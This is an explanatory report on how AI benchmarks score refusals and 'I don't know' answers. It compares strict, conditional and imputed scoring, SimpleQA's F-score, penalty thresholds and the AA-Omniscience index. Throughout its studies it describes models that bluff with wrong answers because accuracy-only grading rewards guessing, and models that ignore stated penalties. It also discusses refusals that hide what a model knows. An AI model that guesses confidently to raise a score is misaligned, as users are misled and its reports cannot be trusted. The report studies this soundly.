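# How capability benchmarks score refusals and "I don't know" answers

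## How a reply becomes a score

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Some benchmarks test language models, which take in text and reply with text, and others test vision-language models, which also take in images. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model got right. To compute it, a program compares each reply with a reference answer and gives one point for a match and zero for anything else.

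"Anything else" includes more than wrong answers. A model may write that it does not know. It may decline because the question touches a restricted subject, or a separate filter may block the request before it reaches the model. The reply may contain the right answer in a form the program cannot recognise, and sometimes no reply arrives. An evaluator can count all of these as errors, leave them out of the calculation, or give them an estimated score. The choice can change a model's score and its place in a ranking.

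Papers use the word "refusal" differently. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to testing from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses it only when safeguards lead a model not to answer. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it when a model declines because it lacks information it needs. This report uses "refusal" on its own to cover both abstentions and policy refusals. An *abstention* is a reply in which the model says it does not know or lacks the evidence. A *policy refusal* is a reply in which the model, or a safeguard around it, declines because of what the request is about.

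### From prompt to average

Xun and colleagues built their benchmark, JMed48k, from 48,862 questions in Japan's licensing examinations for eleven health professions. One question, from the 2024 examination for physicians, asks which profession may not draw blood even on a doctor's instructions. The options are (a) nurse, (b) midwife, (c) public health nurse, (d) pharmacist and (e) clinical laboratory technologist. The official answer is D.

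The evaluator's code first writes a prompt containing the question, the options and an instruction about the form of the answer. That instruction affects how a model can decline. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions with no valid option, a model can reply "Answer: A" or "Answer: ABSTAIN". If a prompt allows only the letters A to E, a model can decline only by departing from the format.

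The code then sends the prompt to the model, often over the internet to a company that runs it. The reply is ordinary text. It may be a single letter, or several paragraphs of reasoning with a letter near the end.

Answer extraction reduces that text to a single option label. Most scoring code relies on regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) gives a typical set of five patterns, which the code tries in a fixed order. One pattern matches "the answer is" followed by a letter, and another matches a letter and a full stop at the start of a line. The study's code also sends the question and the reply to a second language model, GPT-4o mini, with instructions to return only the answer letter. It uses that letter instead of the one from the patterns when both are available.

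Xun and colleagues extract answers with code, without a second model. The code strips stray characters, capitalizes letters, and tries a list of rules in turn until one yields a label that belongs to the question. It accepts the full text of an option, a bare label, a label in a box or in closing parentheses, and phrases such as "the answer is" in English or Japanese. For example, it extracts D from "The answer is d".

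The scorer then compares the extracted answer with the reference answer. Both are D, so the reply earns 1. This rule is called *strict match*, and it gives 0 to any reply whose extracted answer doesn't equal the reference answer. A reply with good reasoning but the wrong final letter earns 0, as does one that names only one of two required options.

To get the final score, the code adds up the ones and divides by the number of questions. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, describes the same process for its multiple-choice tests. Regular expressions extract the letter, each attempt counts as 1 or 0, and the published score is the mean over all attempts.

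Suppose the model had replied "I don't know" instead. Extraction would leave the answer field empty, where a wrong answer would have left a letter. The comparison would still produce a zero in both cases, because neither an empty field nor the wrong answer B matches the correct answer D. Once these zeros are averaged, a reader who has only the published percentage cannot work out how many were wrong answers and how many were "I don't know" replies.

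If the evaluator has saved the model's replies, they can compute new scores without running the model again, which is called *re-scoring*. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs and to read through them by hand, since formatting errors and subtle refusals may not show in aggregate figures.

### Five replies worth zero

Here are five things that could come back when an evaluator asks a model about drawing blood. Each one scores zero under strict match.

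| Reply | Kind | Extracted answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: B" | Wrong answer | B | 0 |
| "I don't know which of these is right." | Abstention | none | 0 |
| "I can't help with questions about medical procedures." | Policy refusal | none | 0 |
| "Only the pharmacist may not draw blood." | Correct answer in an unexpected format | none | 0 |
| An error message from the server | Server error | none | 0 |

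Everything below the top row is a *non-answer*, meaning a reply without a usable answer, whether the model, a safeguard, the extraction code or the server caused it.

The wrong answer is the most informative about ability because the model chose a specific option, the midwife, and that option is incorrect. But this is only one sample. The model may have picked at random, or it may usually apply the rule correctly and have failed this time. On a five-option question, random guessing would have earned the point one time in five.

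"I don't know" is more ambiguous. The model may have had nothing to go on, or it may have leaned towards the pharmacist without enough confidence to commit. Asking again can help distinguish these cases. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models choose to answer, asks for an answer after each abstention. It then measures how many likely errors the abstentions prevented and how often they withheld a correct answer. Without such a follow-up, an evaluator knows that the model did not commit, but not what it would have picked.

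A policy refusal is evidence about a rule or a filter, and the model might still be able to state the law on blood samples correctly. If a filter blocked the request before it reached the model, the zero doesn't measure the model's medical knowledge. The score is still useful for describing the product, because a customer who sends the same question through the same filter will get the same result.

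The sentence about the pharmacist is right, and any human marker would accept it. But none of the rules that Xun and colleagues list would find a label in it, because it contains no option letter and doesn't match the exact text of an option. This is a *parse failure*, a reply from which the scoring code cannot extract an answer even if it contains one. The rate depends heavily on the model and the test. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports rates from zero to more than 98 per cent on multiple-choice benchmarks. Scoring code can also miss a refusal when a benchmark expects one. In *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT*, Nadeau, Kroutikov and colleagues (2024) told models which sentence to use when declining, and a model that declined in other words could lose the credit.

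The server error is not evidence of what the model knows, and most evaluators try to remove such errors before scoring. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, manually reviews whatever still fails, and does not publish results that persistent failures have distorted. The one exception is when every available service for a company's model blocks a particular question. The block may then lower the score, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial. Such a block looks like a technical fault but is a policy refusal, so it takes some care to tell these two causes of a zero apart.

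### Correct, incorrect and refused

To keep refusals visible, an evaluator needs three counts in place of one. Let N be the number of questions, c the number of correct replies, i the number of incorrect ones, and a the number of refusals. Three ratios follow:

- accuracy: c/N
- accuracy on attempted questions: c/(c+i)
- refusal rate: a/N

If a model gets 70 of 100 test questions right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 10, its accuracy is 70 per cent. Its accuracy on attempted questions is 70/90, or about 78 per cent, and its refusal rate is 10 per cent. A *refusal-aware metric* is any metric that counts refusals separately from wrong answers, as the last two do.

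Accuracy is the share of questions the model attempted, called coverage, multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. In the example, 90 per cent times 78 per cent gives 70 per cent. A low accuracy can therefore come from many errors, many refusals, or some of both. Accuracy on attempted questions also means little by itself, and Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, insists on reading it together with coverage. Şenol also reports i/N, the share of all questions the model answered wrongly, which is the most relevant figure when wrong answers are the main source of harm.

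The three counts add up to N only once the evaluator decides how to count parse failures and server errors. Xun and colleagues count both as wrong answers, along with any question whose result is missing. Şenol compares ordinary prompting, which forces the model to choose an option, with a method that lets it abstain. Malformed replies count as wrong under ordinary prompting, but under the abstaining method Şenol reports them separately and excludes them from the accuracy on attempted questions.

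Only 51 of 8,987 replies were malformed in each forced-choice condition, but leaving them out would raise the accuracy of forced-choice prompting by about half a point. By comparison, Şenol reports that forced-choice prompting improves on step-by-step prompting by 2.8 points.

For the refusals themselves there are three main conventions, and Xun and colleagues define all of them. *Strict scoring* keeps refusals in the denominator and counts them as wrong. *Conditional scoring* drops refused questions, so that accuracy covers only the questions the model attempted. *Imputed scoring* gives refused questions the accuracy the model reaches when an evaluator makes it guess. The guesses come from a *forced guess*, a second request that repeats the refused question and tells the model to answer anyway. (Strict scoring and strict match are different things. Strict match concerns how closely an answer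 must agree with the reference; strict scoring concerns what a refusal is worth.)

One formula covers all of these. Write g for the accuracy that the evaluator credits to the refused questions. The score is then

(c + g × a) / N

Strict scoring sets g to zero, while imputed scoring measures it from the model's forced guesses. If the model in the example got a quarter of those guesses right, its ten refusals would add 2.5 points and its score would be 72.5 per cent. Conditional scoring gives the same result as setting g to c/(c+i), which credits the model with doing as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. That is generous if the model refuses mostly hard questions. Strict scoring is severe on a multiple-choice test, where even a random choice would sometimes be right.

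Evaluators face a similar decision about replies they cannot parse, and they also disagree about it. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompt wording affects vision-language models, tries regular expressions, then a second model, and counts a reply as incorrect if neither can parse it.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unparseable replies out of the accuracy calculation. The reason given is that they reflect faults in the model, not the parser: contradictory answers, answers lost in thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models generate), and endless repetition of a character. This seems to be a better argument for counting these replies as wrong, since if the model really failed to produce an answer, dropping the question inflates its accuracy.

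*ABCD* (2026) picks an option at random when the model gives none. On a ten-option question, this earns a tenth of a point on average, so it amounts to imputed scoring with the evaluator's code making the guess.

### The case for counting refusals as wrong

There are good reasons to choose strict scoring on purpose, though it can look like a lazy by-product of code that checks whether two labels are equal.

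Keeping refused questions in the total gives every model the same denominator. Xun and colleagues, for example, compute every model's overall score over the same 12,484 test questions from JMed48k. Conditional scoring counts only the questions a model did not refuse. If one model refuses the hardest tenth of the test and another refuses nothing, their percentages cover different sets of questions, and part of any gap between them comes from that difference.

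Strict scoring also removes the reward for skipping questions. A model that correctly answered one easy question out of 100 and refused the rest would score 100 per cent under conditional scoring but 1 per cent under strict scoring. Developers are unlikely to do anything this extreme, but they do tune models against benchmarks, and a model tuned to refuse whenever it seemed likely to be wrong would get a higher conditional score without knowing any more. Xun and colleagues give this as a main reason for their rule. They add that a licensing examination measures whether answers are correct, not how well a candidate chooses which questions to leave blank.

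Strict scoring also has a practical advantage, which matters more as replies get longer and less uniform. Unlike conditional and imputed scoring, it doesn't require a person or program to decide which replies are refusals. Any reply without a correct answer earns zero, whether it is an abstention, a policy refusal or an evasive wrong answer, so mislabeling one as another cannot change the score. The extraction code can still miss a correct answer.

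Finally, a person who asks a question and gets no answer has not received the help they wanted. The score c/N is the right measure of how often a model answers correctly when asked, whatever the reason for any refusals.

This last argument is more limited than the others. A person who gets a wrong answer has not been helped either, and may act on that answer. Şenol compares an abstaining model to a physician who refers a difficult case to a specialist. In that case the patient leaves without a diagnosis, but the physician has not failed as they would have by giving a wrong one. If that is right, a refusal and an error should not always receive the same score.

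An evaluator can report refusals without changing the denominator, by dividing correct answers, errors and refusals all by the same N and publishing the three figures side by side. This keeps the comparison between models fair and still shows how often each model refused. Xun and colleagues do something close to this. Their headline figures use strict scoring, and for the models whose refusals they could measure, an appendix gives the refusal rates and the results under the other two rules.

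## SimpleQA: how accuracy favours a model that guesses

OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark counts correct answers, errors and refusals separately. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes it as a test of whether models "know what they know". The benchmark has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Another asks which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV).

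The questions are deliberately hard: their writers saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one model got it wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the surviving questions, and from the disagreements they estimate that about 3 per cent of the benchmark is faulty. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later removed wrong labels and repeated questions, rebalanced the topics, and released the resulting set of 1,000 questions.

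Because of this selection, most models face many SimpleQA questions that they cannot answer from memory. How a model handles those questions strongly affects its score.

### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

SimpleQA has no answer options, so a second language model reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup (Wout Weghorst).

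| Grade | Rule | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the full reference answer and contradicts no part of it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Does not give the full reference answer, but does not contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

A hedge doesn't change the grade by itself. A right answer is graded correct even if the reply adds that it may be mistaken, and a wrong answer is graded incorrect even if it is offered as a guess. Under the grader's instructions, if the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

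The "not attempted" grade covers "I don't know", requests for more context, and advice to look the answer up online. It would also cover a policy refusal, but a safeguard seems unlikely to block a question about a television station, so nearly all "not attempted" grades on SimpleQA are probably abstentions.

Wei and colleagues did not intend accuracy to stand alone. Their ideal model gets as many questions right as it can and leaves alone those where it is not confident. They therefore report accuracy together with accuracy on attempted questions, and combine the two in an F-score, which is their harmonic mean. With c correct answers, i errors and a refusals, this comes to

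F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

A model that answers every question and gets 30 per cent right has an F-score of 30 per cent. A model that is right on 80 per cent of its attempts needs to get only 19 per cent of all questions right to reach the same score.

The F-score still rewards some guessing, as the researcher Adam Kalai pointed out to the SimpleQA team. The SimpleQA paper shows that a model always gains by answering when it has a better than even chance of being right, but the actual threshold is lower. Suppose a model replaces one refusal with an answer that has probability p of being correct. On average, the F-score's numerator grows by 2p and its denominator grows by 1, so the score rises whenever p is more than half of the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4 per cent, so any guess with a better than 19.2 per cent chance of being right would have raised its score on average.

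Wei and colleagues also describe a *net score* without this loophole. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal, and a fixed negative amount for an error. But someone has to choose the penalty, and Wei and colleagues admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

In the 2024 results, whether GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher depends on the measure. GPT-4o got 38.2 per cent of the questions right and left only 1.0 per cent unattempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 per cent right and left 35.0 per cent unattempted. GPT-4o leads by more than nine points on accuracy and by about three on the F-score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads on the share of attempted questions answered correctly, by 44.5 per cent to 38.0. It also leads if one point is deducted for each error, scoring −7.2 to GPT-4o's −22.6.

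### Two small models from OpenAI

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a more extreme case from a later pair of models, comparing o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the other three follow from them.

| Measure (per cent) | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Refused | 52 | 1 |
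| Accuracy on attempted questions | 46 | 24 |
| F-score | 30 | 24 |
| Net score, one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. But its error rate is 49 points higher, almost three times GPT-5-mini's, and it is behind on every measure that takes account of errors. Deducting just a twentieth of the credit for a correct answer for each wrong one is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

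In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether o4-mini has slightly more knowledge by running both models on the full benchmark in two ways. In one run, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, it also included a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
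|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is more accurate than o4-mini, so o4-mini's lead in the ordinary run came from its readiness to answer, not from knowing more facts. The differences in accuracy are statistically significant in both settings (P < 0.01).

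This second run also gives a rough value for g, the accuracy that an evaluator credits to refused questions. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its refusal rate fell by 61.7 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly 9 per cent of the additional answers were right, which is much closer to the zero of strict scoring than to the 43 per cent that conditional scoring would credit. It also means that GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to hold back. The Refusal Index uses a more direct method, in which the refused questions are asked again.

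### Why abstaining never pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that this problem comes from the scoring rule and would arise with any model. If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best reply, however unsure the model is.

Suppose a question has a finite number of plausible answers, at least one of which earns the point. The model can assign each answer a probability of being correct, and that probability is the answer's expected score. Since at least one answer must be correct, the probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. An abstention always scores zero, so the model has a higher expected score if it gives that answer.

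The advantage of guessing can be very small. In OpenAI's example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and names a date at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, it would on average score about ten points and give about 3,640 wrong birthdays, while a model that said "I don't know" each time would score zero. Web search helps a model answer more questions correctly, but when the search finds nothing useful, a guess still has a higher expected score than an abstention.

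The proof shows which reply is best under the rule, but not that models produce replies this way, and most are given no information about how an evaluator will score them. Kalai and colleagues explain the guessing by the role of developers, who use benchmark scores when they select training data, methods and versions of a model. If versions that guess score higher each time, developers tend to keep them.

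This argument about incentives seems plausible, but it doesn't include any measurement of how strong the effect is. The effect clearly isn't decisive in every case, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

The same article also explains where the false answers come from. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. It can learn the patterns of grammar and spelling, but it cannot work out an obscure person's birthday from patterns. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has had only this first stage of training should give false answers to at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions. This holds even if the text contains no errors. Later training can teach the model to abstain on such questions,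 but the model then looks worse when it is scored on accuracy.

### Ten benchmarks and "I don't know"

How much this matters in practice depends on how many influential benchmarks use right-or-wrong grading. *Why language models hallucinate*, a preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), examines four prominent leaderboards. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a test of their own. Together the four use ten benchmarks, which the preprint classifies as follows.

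| Benchmark | How a reply earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Correct option in a multiple-choice question | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Correct option or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5), Omni-MATH | Answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Correct option or equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | A program confirms that the reply follows the instructions | None |
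| SWE-bench | Software patch passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model marks the reply from 1 to 10 | Partial |

WildBench, the one exception, uses real conversations between people and chatbots, but its marking scheme may still favour bluffing. It gives 3 or 4 to a poor reply that does not help the user meaningfully, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that has problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could easily score 3 or 4.

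Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares the confidence a model states with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain why this cannot replace counting false answers. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0 per cent confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed only ten benchmarks, which they chose for influence. That sample supports a claim about what developers aim for better than a claim about benchmarks in general. The full HELM collection, for instance, has hundreds of evaluations, some of which give credit for "I don't know". The survey also dates from June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. The survey does not include Artificial Analysis's Omniscience Index, which subtracts points for wrong answers and scores refusals as zero.

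### How sure a model should be before it answers

A penalty for errors changes the best strategy, and the size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs L points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is greater than zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only if p exceeds

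t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold t is 3/4. A model that is 80 per cent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, and should answer. At 70 per cent it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50 per cent and a penalty of 9 gives 90 per cent. With no penalty the threshold is zero, which is the case in the proof above. (The preprint misprints the penalty for a 75 per cent threshold as 2. It is 3.)

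A model's net score on a whole test is likewise positive only if its accuracy on attempted questions is higher than the threshold t. Wei and colleagues therefore say that, with a penalty of 9, a model must get at least 90 per cent of its attempts right, which none of the models they tested in 2024 did.

An evaluator can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstentions. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores t, and an error scores 0. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. Subtracting t and dividing by 1 − t converts these scores back into penalties, so 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. Kalai and colleagues use the partial-credit version in their main experiment because they find it simpler to explain, and a small test with penalties gave similar results.

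Human examinations have long used both approaches. The preprint's examples include the Indian entrance examinations JEE, NEET and GATE, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates in these examinations can read the rule before they begin, whereas AI benchmarks with penalties have usually applied them after the model has replied.

Kalai and colleagues propose *open-rubric* questions, which, unlike *closed-rubric* questions, state how errors and abstentions will be scored. They argue that no single penalty suits every use. Making up the meaning of an acronym does much less harm than making up the load limit of an elevator. If an evaluator keeps the penalty secret, a cautious model may do well on one test and badly on another because its developers guessed the evaluator's preferences correctly only for the first. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can adapt to each test and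 could, in principle, be the best at every threshold.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to add these instructions to the benchmarks people already follow. It argues that a few separate tests for false answers will have little influence while hundreds of established ones continue to reward guessing.

### Four models and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues tested whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces false answers. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two replies agree. If they do, it gives the first reply; otherwise, it abstains.

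Earlier evidence suggests that such a check should work on these questions. Wei and colleagues asked models the same SimpleQA question 100 times and found that the more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely the answer was to be correct.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each answered all 4,326 questions with and without the check. In the closed-rubric condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the open-rubric condition, it also explained the scoring, with thresholds equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, the model is instructed never to abstain, so the check instead has it pick the better of its two replies.

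These are the mean scores for penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
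| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column of scores shows ordinary accuracy. The check lowers it for all four models, by 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by as many as 13 for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at this column would leave the check out.

The second column shows the score for the same replies with one point deducted for each error, so the difference between the two columns is the share of questions the model got wrong. For GPT-5, this share falls from 44 per cent to 14 when it uses the check. It gives 30 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and 7 fewer correct ones, but accuracy reflects only the drop in correct answers. The share of wrong answers also falls from 47 per cent to 15 for Grok 4, from 28 to 9 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 30 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

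The check improves every model's score at every penalty under open rubrics. With a penalty of 1, the gains range from 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for GPT-5. With no penalty, the gains are only 1 or 2 points, whereas the check lowered accuracy under closed rubrics.

Not all of this is due to the open rubric, though. With a penalty of 1, the check also helps all four models under the closed rubric, and by at least as much, so an undisclosed penalty would have been enough to make the check attractive. The comparison with no penalty involves two different procedures, since the model chooses between its replies under the open rubric but may abstain under the closed one. That result means that a model can use a second reply to abstain when errors are penalised and to guess better when they are not, if the prompt states the penalty. It does not show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

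The rows without the check show more clearly how models respond when the prompt states the scoring rule. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 rises from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 doubles its score to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro gains 3 points. Only the prompt changed, so these gains come from the models adjusting their replies to the rule.

With no penalty and no check, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rises from 37 to 46 per cent when it is prompted to make its best guess. The other three models gain at most one percentage point. Claude Opus 4.5 gains more because it had been refusing much more often. Under the closed rubric, it answered 37 per cent of the questions correctly and 30 per cent incorrectly, and refused about a third, while the other models refused between 1 and 7 per cent.

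Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 by 12 points when both models saw only the question, and by 4 when both were instructed to guess. Most of the 12-point gap therefore came from Claude Opus 4.5's greater caution, and the closed-rubric score understated what it knew.

If the gain came from the questions the models had refused, Claude Opus 4.5 got roughly a quarter of them right and GPT-5-mini about 9 per cent. An evaluator who wants to give refused questions a fair value therefore has to measure this rate for each model, because one standard value would be too low for Claude Opus 4.5 or too high for GPT-5-mini.

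At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means a model was right on fewer than 75 per cent of the questions it answered. A model that abstained on every question would have scored higher. The four models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylized. They used each model's default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table is a poor guide to which company's model is best. The check also takes a lot of computation, because it needs two replies and a comparison for each question.

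### Whether models act on a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are limited because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose doesn't specify a penalty for a wrong answer. Closed-rubric questions are more like this, and a model could do very well when penalties are explicit but still bluff when they aren't. They suggest that closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each context could measure whether a model's answers reflect how serious an error would be, although those harms are hard to quantify. They also accept that three grades are crude, since a model can express uncertainty with phrases such as "I would guess".

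A stated penalty may also fail to change a model's behaviour. *I-CALM* cites earlier evidence that language models often abstain about as much even when the penalty for a false answer changes a great deal, and its own experiments suggest the same.

The study's prompts state the score for each kind of reply. In the standard version, a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −1, and "I don't know" scores 0.4. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p). The best strategy is to answer when this is greater than the score for abstaining, which in the standard version means when the model is more than 70 per cent sure. The threshold is 60 per cent if abstaining scores 0.2, and 90 per cent if it scores 0.8.

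GPT-5 mini barely distinguished between these cases. The researchers gave it 14,267 questions from PopQA, a benchmark that emphasises obscure facts, and also asked it to state its confidence. With no reward for abstaining, it answered 85 per cent of the questions. A reward of 0.2 lowered this to 69 per cent, but a reward of 0.8 lowered it only to 65 per cent. Even with the 0.8 reward, 40 per cent of its answers were wrong. A model that estimated its chances of being right accurately and followed the rule would have got fewer than 10 per cent of its answers wrong.

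More extreme values had surprisingly little effect. When the researchers raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, the best strategy was to answer only with more than 99 per cent confidence, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong went from 41.8 per cent to 42.5. When they offered 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a correct answer, the best strategy was to answer nothing. GPT-5 mini did become more cautious, but it still gave about two thirds of its correct answers. It appears to respond much more to whether abstaining is rewarded than to the number of points at stake.

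The full I-CALM prompt adds five principles, including telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56 per cent of the PopQA questions, compared with 97 per cent under a plain prompt, and the error rate among its answers fell from 53 per cent to 36. Its abstentions were reasonably well targeted. Judging by the best guess it gave after each one, it withheld 64 per cent of its wrong answers and only 19 per cent of its correct ones. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, adding the principles improved the targeting more than adding the reward did.

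The method did much less for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA Verified. The model abstained on about a quarter of the questions, and 87 per cent of its answers were wrong, the same share as with a plain prompt. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those in which the model stated the highest confidence, worked slightly better.

These results are less encouraging than those of Kalai and colleagues, whose four models all did better after reading the rule at a penalty of 1. One possible reason is that I-CALM ran GPT-5 mini at its minimum reasoning effort, which may have limited the model's ability to weigh the stakes. But in both studies, models answered too often when errors carried a heavy penalty.

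A low open-rubric score is hard to interpret. A model that does badly with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers may lack the facts, may know many of them but be poor at judging when it is likely to be wrong, or may judge this well but fail to apply the stated rule. An evaluator can narrow this down by running the same questions with no penalty, where the model should always guess, and by asking for a confidence figure with each answer. If the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones but the model still answers when its confidence is below the threshold, the problem is in how it applies the rule.

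## AA-Omniscience: subtracting wrong answers and leaving refusals at zero

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduces a benchmark of the same name that is meant to remove the reward for guessing. The benchmark's main score deducts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for each refusal.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

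An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, rewrote ambiguous ones, and dropped those it could not repair. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many labs and used the results to keep the set hard, so low scores partly reflect this selection. They acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 might favour OpenAI's models.

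The prompt includes the topic and an instruction to give only the answer. It also instructs a model that does not know, or needs more context or tools, to make this clear, because that is better than a wrong answer. The rubric is therefore only partly open, since the prompt indicates that an error is worse than an abstention but not how much worse. A model that answers only when it is 90 per cent sure follows the instruction, but one that answers when it is 40 per cent sure arguably does too.

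A second language model then gives each reply one of four grades. The examples below are for a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8.

| Grade | Example reply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" | 1 |
| Partially correct | "25" | 0 |
| Incorrect | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | −1 |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table" | 0 |

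AA-Omniscience sometimes draws the line between these grades differently from SimpleQA. In one example from the grader's instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The reply is that the model is not aware of who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grade is "not attempted" because the reply includes a statement that the model does not know. A model can apparently add a guess to an "I don't know" answer on AA-Omniscience without risking a point, unlike on SimpleQA.

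"Not attempted" also covers policy refusals and empty replies, so the published figures do not show whether a model lacked a fact or its safeguards stopped it from answering. This matters more here than on SimpleQA because questions on health and software are more likely to trigger a filter. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 9 per cent of the questions went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead.

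### The hallucination rate and its denominator

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the questions not attempted. N is their total. Jackson and colleagues report three main metrics:

- Omniscience Index: 100(c − i)/N
- accuracy: c/N
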